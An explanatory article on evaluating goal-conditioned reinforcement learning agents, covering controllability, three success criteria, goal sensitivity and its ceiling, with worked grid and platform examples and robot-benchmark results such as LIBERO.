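# Measuring an agent's competence by its control over its future states

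## What does it mean for an agent to steer its own future?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent, such as a robot or game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many of the field's best-known successes came from agents that learned a single task. A goal-conditioned agent instead takes its goal as an input and tries to bring about whatever outcome a user names, such as reaching a place or arranging objects. Such an agent is harder to evaluate than one trained for one task, because no single task represents all the goals a user might name. One proposal is to measure how much the agent's future changes to match the goal it is given. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) formalized this proposal mathematically in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*.

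The proposal addresses a problem of evidence, which is that seeing an agent reach a goal isn't enough to show that the agent is competent. Suppose a visitor to an unfamiliar town gets a message asking her to come to the railway station, and she arrives twenty minutes later. She may be good at finding her way. Or the station may be so well signposted that almost anyone who set out for it would arrive. Or she may have boarded a bus to the station before she read the message, and would have ended up there even if the message had named the museum.

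We could distinguish the cases by sending messages that name other destinations. If we ask the bus passenger to come to the museum, she still gets off at the station. The visitor who followed the signposts may well get lost if none lead to the museum, while the good navigator reaches both places. To judge the results fairly, we also have to know what the town makes possible. If signposts lead to every destination, a perfect record owes a good deal to them, and if a flood has closed the road to the museum, failing to get there doesn't show that the visitor lacks skill.

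### States, policies and returns

A floor of four square cells is enough to introduce the standard vocabulary. A and B form the top row, with C below A and D below B. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the cell where the agent stands. The agent has two *actions*, moving across to the other cell in its row or vertically to the other cell in its column. The floor is slippery, so the agent goes the way it chose with probability 0.9 and slides into the other neighbouring cell with probability 0.1. A *transition probability*, written p(s′ | s, a), is the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For example, moving across from A leads to B with probability 0.9 and to C with probability 0.1.

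A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), chooses actions based on the current state s and a supplied goal g. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2024) treats learning such a policy as a special case of learning many tasks at once, in which each goal state defines a task. On the four-cell floor, a sensible goal-conditioned policy moves horizontally from A when the goal is B and vertically when the goal is C. A policy that doesn't depend on the goal might move horizontally in both cases.

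An agent's *trajectory* is the sequence of states it passes through, with the actions between them. An agent in A whose goal is D might move across to B and then vertically to D. If the agent's policy is always to try that route first, this trajectory has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, since either move can slip.

*Reward* is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, for example 1 when it first arrives at the goal and 0 at all other times. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the first step counts in full, one on the second step counts 0.9, and one on the third counts 0.81. The *return* of a policy is the average total discounted reward it collects. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together are usually called a *Markov decision process* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020, *Autotelic Agents with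 Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*).

The return for reaching D from A is about 0.88. The first move lands in B or C, and both border D, so the second move succeeds with probability 0.9 in either case. If that move fails, the agent goes back to A and starts again. The return is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 for arriving on the second step, plus 0.09 × 0.729 for arriving on the fourth, and so on.

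Most of the 0.88 comes from the layout of the floor and the generous discount. An agent that tosses a coin for every move reaches D on the second step half the time, and the same sum gives it a return of about 0.76.

### Influence in bits

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s to analyse communication, offers a way to measure how much one thing depends on another. Its basic quantity is *entropy*, the uncertainty about a variable X:

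H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since a guess of heads is usually right, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For a goal G and the state S′ in which the agent ends up,

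I(G; S′) = H(G) − H(G | S′)

where H(G | S′) is the uncertainty about the goal that remains, on average, once someone has seen the end state. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent's goal is B or C, and the agent makes one move from A towards it. An onlooker who does not know the goal starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. On seeing the agent land in B, the onlooker can be 90 per cent sure that B was the goal, which leaves about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits. An agent that always moves across lands in B nine times in ten under either goal, so the onlooker learns nothing about which one it had, and the mutual information is zero.

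*Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information between an input and an output that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. Here the input is the agent's action in A and the output is its next cell. If the agent uses its two actions equally often, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If it chooses to move across nine times in ten, the mutual information is only about 0.21 bits, because its next cell is easier to predict without knowing the action. Equal use is the best possible strategy on this floor, so the capacity is 0.53 bits. Capacity depends on the floor, not on how often the agent uses each action. If the floor were dry and the agent never slipped, the capacity would be 1 bit. If the agent slid the wrong way half the time, its two actions would have identical effects and the capacity would be zero, however it chose between them.

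### Ability and aim

"Control" can refer to three things that differ in practice: what an environment allows, what an agent can do when given a goal, and what the agent pursues when it isn't given one.

Which future states an agent can reach depends on its current state. In one of the simulated tasks that Bortkiewicz and colleagues built, a four-legged robot has to push a box aside to reach a goal. If it pushes the box in the wrong direction, even an ideal policy can no longer complete the task, so a tester who started the robot from that state would learn nothing about its skill.

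The environment limits what the agent can do on command, and the agent may fall far short of that limit. The agent that always moves across could exert 0.53 bits of influence from cell A but exerts none. Training could improve this agent, but it would have nothing to learn on the floor where it slides the wrong way half the time.

Colas and colleagues start from a psychological definition of a goal as a representation of something in the future that an organism has committed itself to approaching or avoiding. Their version for reinforcement learning pairs a compact description of the goal with a function that measures progress towards it. In standard multi-goal reinforcement learning, the experimenter supplies both. Colas and colleagues call agents that generate their own goals *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end". They add that engineers can often make an externally directed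 agent autotelic by building in a goal generator. If so, the part of an agent that picks goals is separable from the part that reaches them, and two agents with the same goal-conditioned policy might behave quite differently when nobody gives them a goal.

Measures of control over future states assess what the environment allows and what the agent can do when given a goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues, for instance, have the tester draw the goal at random, with every state equally likely. A high score is evidence that the agent can reach whatever state it is assigned, but not of where it would go without an assigned goal. An agent that pursues one fixed goal very well could score very badly.

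### Controllability, goals and information

Engineers first worked out which states an environment allows an agent to reach. IEEE's *Controllability* credits Rudolf Kalman with formalising controllability in 1960. In *Mathematical Control Theory*, Sontag (1998) defines a state z as reachable from a state x if some sequence of inputs takes the system from x to z. The *reachable set* of x contains every such z, and a system is *completely controllable* if every state is reachable from every other.

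On a dry version of the four-cell floor, the agent can reach B and C from A in one move, and A and D in two. The same holds, with the letters changed, from every other cell, so the floor is completely controllable. Sontag proves that in a system with n states, n − 1 steps are always enough to reach every reachable state, because any longer path passes through some state twice and the loop can be cut out. However, the agent starting from A is always in A or D after an even number of moves and in B or C after an odd number, so no single number of moves works for all four destinations.

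Kalman's original definition, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, was narrower. He called a state controllable if some input brings it to the zero state, the system's resting point, in finite time. He had in mind regulators that drive an error to exactly zero. His example of an uncontrollable system has two identical processes that share one input. If both respond to the input equally, an operator can push their sum up or down but cannot affect how the difference between them changes. Gilbert (1963) quotes a broader wording from Kalman, which requires that an input be able to take any initial state to any desired state.

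The difference between the two wordings is the bus passenger's case again. Sontag asks readers to find a system in which every state can reach zero but zero can reach no other state. The simplest answer is a system whose next state is zero whatever the input. Every state gets to zero, but the operator has no influence. Kalman excluded such systems by assuming that, when a system moves in discrete steps, its uncontrolled motion is reversible. Without such an assumption, reaching one particular state proves very little about control. The broader definition avoids this problem because it covers all destinations.

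Controllability still does not measure competence. It is a yes-or-no property, and Sontag warns that a system can pass the mathematical test but be uncontrollable in practice because it is so close to one that fails. More importantly, a system is controllable if a suitable input exists, even if the agent can't find it, just as streets may connect the station to the museum even if a visitor can't find the way.

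The agent's side came from research on learning. Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) presented an algorithm for an agent whose goal keeps changing. Q-learning, the standard method then, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, but it doesn't use what different goals have in common. Kaelbling's algorithm carried knowledge over from one goal to another, and it beat Q-learning in a moderately large artificial environment with random outcomes. Bortkiewicz and colleagues trace to the same paper the technique, now common in the field, of treating a run that missed its goal as a successful demonstration of how to reach the place where it ended. For example, an agent that set out for the museum but ended up at the library can use that run to learn how to reach the library.

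Kalman modelled his programme on Shannon's information theory and hoped eventually to say how much information a given kind of control requires. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv applied Shannon's quantities directly to agents and proposed *empowerment*, the most information that an agent's choices could carry about its future states. Empowerment is a matter of degree and accounts for chance, unlike complete controllability as Sontag defines it. But like controllability, it describes what the agent could do and doesn't refer to any goal the agent has been given.

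In May 2026 Modirshanechi, Eysenbach, Dayan and Schulz included the agent's goal in their account of control. Informally, they say an agent is in control if it can steer the course of events to match its "intentions" (their quotation marks). The formal version does not require the agent to have mental states, because the intention is the goal that the policy receives as input. An agent is good at reaching goals when its trajectory depends strongly, and in the right way, on the goal it receives. They measure this by *goal sensitivity*, which is the agent's average success when it pursues the goal that the tester scores, minus its average success when it pursues a goal drawn at random. The two averages are equal for the bus passenger, since she gets off at the station whatever the message says.

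## What counts as reaching a goal?

Goal sensitivity is a difference between two averages of success, so a tester has to define success before computing goal sensitivity. Suppose the visitor gets a message naming the railway station, arrives after ten minutes, looks round and walks on. Whether she did what the message asked depends on why somebody wanted her there. If a friend might come looking for her at any moment, she should have stayed. If a photographer is taking a group picture at noon, she only had to be there at noon. If she had to buy a ticket before the office closed, she could leave once she had it.

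Versions of all three rules appear in research on goal-conditioned agents. Modirshanechi and colleagues define each one formally and prove that the best behaviour under one rule can differ from the best under another.

### Three criteria

S(t) is the agent's state after t steps. In the formulas below, the agent starts in state s and pursues goal g, and J is the agent's return.

With a *persistent goal*, the agent earns a reward every time it is at the goal, and later rewards count for less:

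J = (1 − γ) × [P(S(1) = g) + γ P(S(2) = g) + γ² P(S(3) = g) + …]

The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. An agent that reaches the goal on its first step and stays there forever gets a total of 1.

With *exact timing*, only the agent's state after K steps matters:

J = P(S(K) = g)

The agent could pass through the goal several times before step K and still get nothing.

With an *opportunity window*, the agent earns a reward for its first arrival, provided that it arrives within K steps. If T is the step on which it first arrives,

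J = the average of γ^(T − 1), with 0 for any run in which T is greater than K

Here γ can be as high as 1, in which case J is the probability of arriving in time. What the agent does after arriving doesn't affect J. A single run can also satisfy several goals. An agent that goes from A through B to D within the window succeeds whether its goal was B or D, whereas it can be in only one place at exactly step K.

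Under all three criteria, an agent that stops one cell short of the goal earns no more than one that never moved. The criteria don't cover every case. Modirshanechi and colleagues mention a variant that rewards the agent for every visit to the goal up to a deadline. The right choice depends on the task. *A tale of two goals* (2025) gives the example of pole-balancing, where balancing the pole briefly is not enough because it has to stay upright until the run ends.

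On the slippery four-cell floor, the same agent can get very different returns under different criteria. Suppose it starts in A, has D as its goal, and moves towards D whenever D is adjacent. Its return of 0.88, calculated earlier, was for an opportunity window with no deadline and γ = 0.9. Under exact timing, its return is 0.9 with K = 2 but zero with K = 3, because after an odd number of moves the agent is always in B or C. With a persistent goal and γ = 0.9, its return is about 0.43, because it cannot stand still and so can be in D on every other step at most. No agent could get a higher return in any of these cases, so the differences come entirely from the criterion.

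### The state at a random moment

The persistent-goal return is a sum of rewards, but it is also a probability. Suppose that after every step, the agent's run stops with probability 1 − γ. The number of steps t then follows a geometric distribution, with probability (1 − γ)γ^(t − 1). With γ = 0.5, half of all runs stop after the first step, a quarter after the second and an eighth after the third. The average run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is two for γ = 0.5 and a hundred for γ = 0.99. The *discounted future state* is the agent's state when the run stops.

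How likely is the examiner to find the agent at its goal? For each step t, we multiply the chance that the run stops there by the chance that the agent is at the goal at that point. Adding up the results gives

(1 − γ) P(S(1) = g) + (1 − γ)γ P(S(2) = g) + (1 − γ)γ² P(S(3) = g) + …

This is the persistent-goal return, term by term. The return therefore equals the probability that the discounted future state is the goal.

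A persistent goal is therefore equivalent to exact timing with a random K, as long as K has this geometric distribution and the agent doesn't know its value. The two returns are equal for every policy, so they always rank agents in the same order. K must be hidden because an agent that knew the examiner would stop the run after two steps might take a gamble that would otherwise make no sense.

Papers differ on where the sum begins. *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* (ICLR Blogposts) includes the starting state, while Modirshanechi and colleagues begin with the state after the first step. For an agent that starts away from its goal, including the starting state multiplies the return by γ. With γ = 0.5, this halves every score without changing which agent does best, so raw figures from two papers may not be comparable even when both use a persistent goal.

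### Crossing the river

Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that the criteria can conflict with the example of an agent that has to cross a river. The agent starts at the first position on the bank, and at each step it can walk on or jump. If it keeps walking, it passes a second and a third position and reaches the goal on its third step without risk. A jump succeeds with probability 0.08 from the first position and 0.10 from the second. If a jump fails, the agent never reaches the goal. Let γ = 0.5 and K = 2, and suppose the agent stays at the goal once it gets there.

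The agent has three sensible plans: jump at once, walk one step and then jump, or walk all the way round by the bridge.

With a persistent goal, crossing the bridge gives the highest return. The agent reaches the goal at step 3 and stays there, so its return is the chance that the examiner lets the run last at least three steps, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Jumping at once gets it to the goal at step 1 in 8 per cent of runs, so the return is 0.08. Walking one step first raises the chance of success to 0.10 but delays arrival by a step, so the return is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05.

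If the agent must be at the goal at exactly step 2, the bridge is too slow. Jumping immediately gives it a 0.08 chance of being there on time, while walking one step and then jumping gives it a 0.10 chance. The delay carries no penalty, so the agent should walk first.

The opportunity window also rules out the bridge, but here delay does reduce the value of a jump. Jumping immediately is worth 0.08, and jumping from the second position is worth 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the agent should jump immediately.

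| Plan | Persistent goal | Exact timing | Opportunity window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at once | 0.08 | 0.08 | **0.08** |
| Walk one step, then jump | 0.05 | **0.10** | 0.05 |
| Take the bridge | **0.25** | 0 | 0 |

Modirshanechi and colleagues give a general condition for this three-way split when K = 2. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the chances of a successful jump from the first and second positions, the condition is

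max(√ε₁, ε₂) < γ < ε₁/ε₂ < 1

Each part of the condition corresponds to one of the comparisons above. With a persistent goal, the bridge beats an immediate jump if γ² is greater than ε₁, and beats a jump from the second position if γ is greater than ε₂. Within the window, an immediate jump beats a later one if ε₁ is greater than γε₂. Under exact timing, the later jump wins if ε₂ is greater than ε₁. With the numbers used here, √ε₁ is about 0.283 and ε₁/ε₂ is 0.8, so the condition holds, since 0.283 < 0.5 < 0.8 < 1.

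The paper's table of best actions matches these results. At the first position, the agent should walk under the persistent-goal and exact-timing criteria but jump under the opportunity window. At the second position, with one step gone, it should keep walking under the persistent-goal criterion and jump under the other two. An agent following the best plan for the window never reaches the second position, but one that had wasted its first step would have only that jump left.

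The split depends on the values of γ and K. With γ = 0.9, the later jump is worth 0.09 within the window, so the same plan is best under the window and exact-timing criteria. With γ = 0.2, the bridge is worth only 0.04 under a persistent goal, and an immediate jump becomes the best plan there too. If we keep γ = 0.5 but extend K to 3, the agent has time to use the bridge, which is then the best plan under all three criteria. Proposition 4.1, which the example proves, is only that the best policies differ for some environment, K and γ, so how common such cases are remains open.

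### When the criteria agree

The conflict disappears when only one step counts. The window formula reduces to P(S(1) = g) when K = 1, or when γ = 0 and later rewards are worthless. The persistent-goal formula reduces to the same probability when γ = 0, and the exact-timing formula does when K = 1. On the river bank, the agent's best choice under each of these versions is to jump at once.

It also mostly disappears in a deterministic environment, where nothing happens by chance. The river agent faces a dilemma because its quick route is unreliable. Without chance, each plan gets the agent to the goal at a known step or not at all, so the agent doesn't have to trade reliability for speed. Arriving sooner then improves the return both within a window and with a persistent goal, so taking the shortest path is optimal for both, for any K and any γ strictly between 0 and 1. This result doesn't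 extend to exact timing, because an agent that takes the shortest path may arrive early and, if it can't stop, be somewhere else at step K.

If the window has no deadline, it shares its best policies with the persistent goal even when chance plays a part. This holds for policies that don't change over time, and for the same γ under both criteria. The reason is that the persistent-goal return splits into two factors:

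persistent-goal return from s = window return from s × (1 − γ + γ × persistent-goal return from g)

The first factor measures how well the agent reaches the goal. The second measures how much time it spends there afterwards, and doesn't depend on how it arrived. An agent that leaves the goal, or has to leave it, increases the second factor by returning quickly, which takes the same ability as reaching the goal initially. A policy that is best at reaching the goal from every state therefore maximises both factors. The formula holds for the four-cell floor, where 0.88 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.43) is about 0.43.

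Exact timing and the opportunity window have the same highest possible return when γ = 1 and the agent can wait wherever it is, and one policy achieves it under both. An agent that is at the goal at step K must have reached it by step K, so its return under exact timing can't be higher than its return within the window. Conversely, if we change any policy so that the agent waits at the goal after arriving, every run that succeeded within the window also succeeds at step K. In the river example with γ = 1, the later jump is worth 0.10 both within the window and at step 2.

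As γ approaches 1, two of the criteria turn into older problems. The persistent-goal return approaches the long-run share of time that the agent spends at the goal, which is 0.45 on the slippery floor. The return for a window with no deadline comes to depend on the average time of first arrival. With γ = 0.99 and a certain arrival on step 3, the return is about 0.98, and each further step would lower it by roughly 0.01. Minimising this average time is the *stochastic shortest path* problem. ICLR Blogposts contrasts this problem, which is about getting somewhere quickly, with the persistent goal, which also involves staying there. The average makes sense only if the agent is sure to arrive eventually. ICLR Blogposts requires only that a policy have some chance of arriving, but a jump that fails 92 times in 100 meets that condition and still has an infinite average arrival time.

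For any given policy, the one-step criteria all give the same return, and the persistent goal gives the same return as its random-K counterpart. The results for deterministic environments, unlimited windows and waiting actions guarantee only that some policy is best under both criteria, which may still rank imperfect agents differently. For example, in a deterministic environment with γ = 0.9, one agent might reach the goal on its first step and then wander into a dead end, while another arrives on its third step and stays. A window with no deadline gives the first agent a score of 1 and the second 0.81, while a persistent goal gives them 0.1 and 0.81.

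### Algorithms and comparisons

Each criterion calls for a different way of learning. With a persistent goal, the return from any state is the expected reward on the next step plus γ times the return from the state that follows. This recursive relation, called a *Bellman equation*, is the same at every step, so the agent doesn't need to track time. With a deadline, an agent at the second position on the river bank should jump if it has one step left, but walk on and cross by the bridge if it has two. To do well under exact timing or a finite window, a policy may therefore need the number of remaining steps as an input.

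According to Modirshanechi and colleagues, four well-known methods depend on the persistent-goal version: C-Learning, contrastive RL, LEXA and GoFAR. Each either uses the recursion or relies directly on the discounted future state. For example, contrastive RL, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues use in their benchmark, trains a neural network to tell states that the agent visited later in a run from states in other runs. The network's output estimates, up to a constant factor, how likely the discounted future state is to be the goal after a given action. The agent then learns to choose actions for which this estimate is high.

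The simplest form of Hindsight Experience Replay, a widely used method for learning from failed runs, is closer to exact timing. It replaces the original goal with the state in which a run of K steps ended, so the agent doesn't learn from the states it only passed through. Goal GAN, which generates goals for an agent to practise on, uses the probability of reaching a goal within K steps, so it fits the opportunity window.

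A comparison between agents can therefore go wrong if the tester's criterion differs from the one an agent is following. Suppose a tester compares the bridge-taker with the agent that jumps at once, and counts only arrivals within two steps. The bridge-taker scores 0 and the jumper 0.08, although the bridge-taker always gets across and the jumper fails 92 times in 100. With a persistent goal, the bridge-taker would have scored 0.25 and the jumper 0.08. Each agent follows the best plan for its own criterion, so neither has made a mistake.

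Modirshanechi and colleagues warn that even a slight mismatch between the training and testing criteria may greatly reduce an agent's performance. They also point out that some standard benchmarks are deterministic, where this danger is smaller for agents that are close to optimal. But trained agents are often not close to optimal, and the ranking of agents can flip even in a deterministic environment, as the example of the agent that wanders off after arriving shows.

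A tester who claims that one agent is more competent than another therefore has to name the criterion, along with γ, K or both. The purpose of the task sometimes determines the choice, as it does for pole-balancing. When it doesn't, the claim is safer if the same agent wins under all three criteria. Measuring goal sensitivity also requires this choice, because it compares two averages of one of these returns.

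## How can an agent's competence be told apart from an easy environment?

Once a tester has chosen a criterion of success, they can measure goal sensitivity using a square table of results. The tester puts the agent in a starting state, gives it each possible goal in turn, and records how often it reaches each possible goal state. Each row of the table is a goal given to the agent, and each column is a goal that the tester scores. The diagonal entries show how often the agent reaches the goal it was given, while the other entries show how often it reaches a different one by accident.

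With N goals, the table has N² entries but needs only N sets of trials, because every run fills in a whole row. If the bus passenger sets out for the museum and ends up at the station, the tester records a failure under "museum" and a success under "station".

Modirshanechi and colleagues define goal sensitivity as an average over all pairs of goals. If J(g | g′) is the return that the agent earns for goal g while it pursues goal g′, then

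C = (1/N²) × the sum over all g and g′ of [J(g | g) − J(g | g′)]

Each bracket compares pursuing the scored goal with pursuing some other goal. The J(g | g) terms average to the mean of the diagonal, and the J(g | g′) terms to the mean of the whole table, so C is the diagonal mean minus the table mean.

### Four platforms

Suppose an agent stands on one of four platforms, numbered 1 to 4. It has one action aimed at each platform, including the one it is standing on. Each action lands the agent on the intended platform with probability 0.7 and on each of the other three with probability 0.1. The agent gets a single move, so the three criteria agree, and success is the probability of landing on the goal.

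An agent that uses all four actions and always aims at its goal has a success rate of 0.70. Each row of its table contains one 0.7 and three 0.1s, so the table's mean is 0.25 and C = 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45.

A second agent has learned only two of the actions. It aims at platform 2 when its goal is 2, and at platform 1 when its goal is 1, 3 or 4. Its table looks like this, with the diagonal in bold:

| Goal pursued | Lands on 1 | Lands on 2 | Lands on 3 | Lands on 4 |
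|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.7** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | **0.7** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | **0.1** | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.1** |

The diagonal has a mean of 0.40. The mean of the whole table is still 0.25, so C = 0.15.

An agent that always aims at platform 1, whatever its goal, succeeds with probability 0.7 when the goal is 1 and 0.1 otherwise. Its overall success rate is 0.25, and C is zero. A tester who tried only goal 1 would find all three agents equally good.

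The four-action agent lands on a platform with probability 0.70 when it is aiming there and 0.10 when it is not. The gap is 0.60, but the agent's C is only 0.45, because a goal drawn at random from the four matches the scored goal a quarter of the time, and those pairs add nothing to C. For the same reason, even an agent that never misses has a C of 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of goals. This maximum is 0.75 here and approaches 1 as N grows.

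### Consistency

Modirshanechi and colleagues call a policy *consistent* if, from every starting state, it reaches each goal at least as well when pursuing that goal as when pursuing any other:

J(g | g) ≥ J(g | g′) for every g and g′

In the table, this means no entry is larger than the diagonal entry in its column. A consistent policy cannot have a negative C, since every bracket in the sum is zero or more. But consistency is a weak requirement. The agent that always aims at platform 1 meets it, because its success at each goal is the same whichever goal it is given.

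A fourth agent can aim at every platform but mixes up 3 and 4. It succeeds with probability 0.7 at goals 1 and 2 and 0.1 at goals 3 and 4, so its success rate is 0.40 and its C is 0.15, the same as the two-action agent's. However, it isn't consistent, because it lands on platform 3 more often when its goal is 4 than when its goal is 3. If it mixed up every goal, aiming one platform too high for goals 1 to 3 and at platform 1 for goal 4, its success rate would be 0.10 and its C would be −0.15.

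The mix-up is much easier to repair than a missing skill. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that an engineer can always make a consistent policy from a fixed set of behaviours by picking, for each starting state and goal, the behaviour that does best at that goal. This raises the mixed-up agent's success from 0.40 to 0.70. It doesn't help the two-action agent, which has no behaviour that aims at platform 3 or 4. Two agents with the same C may therefore need different training.

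### The ceiling set by the environment

A low C can also result from the environment. *Objective controllability*, C*, is the highest goal sensitivity that any policy could have from a given state. A consistent policy's C lies between zero and C*.

Modirshanechi and colleagues illustrate the relation with three cases, which we can reproduce on the platforms. Suppose a strong wind scatters every jump, so that each action lands the agent on each platform with probability 0.25. C is then zero for every agent, and so is C*. If the air is still and the actions never miss, C* is 0.75. An agent that aims at its goal then has a C of 0.75, but one that ignores its goal still has a C of zero. A C of zero is therefore evidence of incompetence only if C* is above zero.

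Intermediate cases are harder to tell apart. Suppose a moderate wind reduces the chance of landing on the intended platform to 0.4 and raises the chance of landing on each of the others to 0.2. An agent that always aims at its goal now succeeds 40 per cent of the time and has a C of 0.15. The two-action agent, which never aims at platforms 3 and 4, has the same success rate and C in the calmer environment. The agent in the wind is doing as well as any agent could, because C* there is 0.15. In the calmer environment C* is 0.45, so the two-action agent could triple its C by learning to use the other two actions.

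If the agent has only one move, C* is easy to calculate. For each state, we take the action most likely to reach it and note the probability. If M is the sum of these probabilities, the formula that Modirshanechi and colleagues give for C* simplifies to

C* = (M − 1)/N

They interpret C* in this case as a count of the agent's effectively distinct actions. If all actions have the same effect, M is 1 and C* is zero. If four actions lead with certainty to four different states, M is 4. If each action instead reaches its intended state with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1, M is 2.8 and C* is (2.8 − 1)/4 = 0.45. On the slippery four-cell floor, the agent in A can reach B or C with probability 0.9 each but cannot reach A or D in one move. M is therefore 1.8 and C* is 0.20, even though the agent's two actions work nine times in ten.

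Like empowerment, C* depends only on the environment and the starting state, while C also depends on the policy. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) makes a similar distinction, measured in bits, between the influence an agent could have on its future state and the influence its policy actually has.

### Success equals C plus 1/N

The mean of the whole table was 0.25 for every agent on the platforms. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that this is no coincidence. The first part of their Theorem 5.1 is that, for persistent goals and for exact timing,

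average success = C + 1/N

By definition, C is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the whole table. The mean of the diagonal is the agent's average success, so it remains to show that the mean of the whole table is 1/N.

With exact timing, the row for a goal g′ lists the probabilities that the agent, while pursuing g′, is in each of the N states at step K. The agent must be in exactly one state at that step, so these probabilities add up to 1 and their mean is 1/N. Every row has the same mean, so the mean of the whole table is also 1/N. For a persistent goal, we replace the state at step K with the discounted future state, which is the agent's state when an examiner stops the run at random. The agent is in exactly one state at that moment too, so the mean is still 1/N.

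A policy has the highest possible C exactly when it has the highest possible success, provided that every state counts as a goal and the tester draws all goals equally often. The proof doesn't require the policy to be consistent or the environment to be free of chance.

The argument also explains why an environment can't raise the average success of an agent that ignores its goals. If a slope makes everything slide towards platform 1, goal 1 becomes easier to reach, but the other goals become harder by the same total amount, so the agent's average stays at 1/N.

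### Success minus chance

The theorem also leads to an objection. If C is success minus 1/N, and an agent that ignores its goal scores 1/N, then C seems to be just success with chance subtracted. It ranks agents in the same order as success does, so a tester who wants to know which of two agents is better can use success alone.

The objection is correct about rankings as long as the theorem's conditions hold, but subtracting 1/N still makes a success rate easier to interpret. A success rate of 0.25 means no control if there are four possible goals, but a C of 0.24 if there are a hundred. A tester can also compare C with its ceiling, C*. The success rate has a ceiling too, C* + 1/N, but the rate alone does not show how much of the result the agent was responsible for.

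The choice of zero agrees with a definition of control from outside reinforcement learning. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On this definition, humanity does not control the sunrise, which happens even if nobody does anything, and success by chance alone doesn't count. Goal sensitivity excludes both kinds of success. If an outcome is certain whichever goal the agent pursues, every entry in its column is 1 and the differences are all zero. If the agent reaches a goal by luck, it does so equally often while pursuing other goals, and the differences average out to zero. However, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats setting goals as part of control, while goal sensitivity leaves that to the tester.

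The objection fails once some goals come up more often than others. Suppose the tester names platform 1 in 70 per cent of trials and each of the others in 10 per cent. The agent that always aims at platform 1 then has a success rate of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52, not far below the four-action agent's 0.70. Modirshanechi and colleagues extend C to uneven goals by drawing both the scored goal and the comparison goal with the same uneven probabilities. By this definition, the agent that always aims at platform 1 still has a C of zero, and the four-action agent has one of about 0.29.

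The amount the formula subtracts now varies between agents. It is 0.52 for the agent that always aims at platform 1 and about 0.41 for the four-action agent. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that success must still lie between C plus the probability of the rarest goal and C plus the probability of the most common goal. The success of a policy with the highest C is therefore below the best possible by at most the difference between those two probabilities. That difference is 0.6 here, so the guarantee is weak, although the four-action agent happens to have both the highest C and the highest success.

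### When the scene gives the goal away

In robotics, an agent may score far above 1/N without using its goal, because the starting state reveals the goal. *Vision–language–action models* turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a model trained with its instructions hidden succeeded in 92.3 per cent of trials across three groups of LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.2 per cent for a model trained with instructions. A similar comparison in *LangForce* (2026), on 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, found success rates of 44.6 per cent without instructions and 47.8 per cent with them. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so a model could learn which movements went with which scene.

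The small gaps in these comparisons show that a robot could do nearly as well without the instruction, but not whether a robot given the instruction uses it. The gaps are not values of C, because the model without instructions is a different agent. To test whether a robot uses its instruction, a tester has to change the instruction given to that same trained robot. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with strings such as "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movements as before.

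*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a test very similar to the table of goals. The researchers gave a robot policy the instruction for one task, then checked the completion conditions of every task to see which one it had carried out. They also compared groups of tasks that differ in how easily the robot can infer the task from the scene. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks begin from the same scene, so the robot needs the instruction to identify the task. In LIBERO-Spatial, all ten tasks share one goal and differ only in where the objects start, so the instruction is redundant. When the instructions were unreadable, a policy trained on all the groups succeeded in 82 to 86 per cent of trials on LIBERO-Spatial but only 10 per cent on LIBERO-Goal.

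With ten goals, a robot that carries out the same task every time scores 1/N, or 10 per cent. A policy in the same study completed 97 per cent of the LIBERO-Goal tasks when it had readable instructions and a clear camera image. If each run completes at most one of the ten tasks, the mean of the policy's whole table is at most 0.10, so its C is at least 0.87, out of a possible 0.90. C can't be estimated this way from the success rates on LIBERO-Spatial, because the tester never asks for different goals from the same starting state.

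Robot policies rely at least partly on their instructions. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), replacing instructions with random sentences lowered the success of all four models tested, on every group of tasks. Replacing only the noun that names an object had its largest effect on LIBERO-Goal, where the robot has to rely on the instruction.

A low C doesn't show why an agent fails. The paper with the swapped-instruction test also reports a test with a degraded camera image, in which success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 97 to 11 per cent even with the original instruction. This is close to the result with unreadable instructions, but here the robot could no longer see well enough to act. In the theory, C* is the best that any policy could do with full knowledge of the state, so a bad camera lowers C and leaves C* unchanged. A tester who treats the camera as part of the environment would have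 to calculate a different ceiling, using only policies that see the degraded image.

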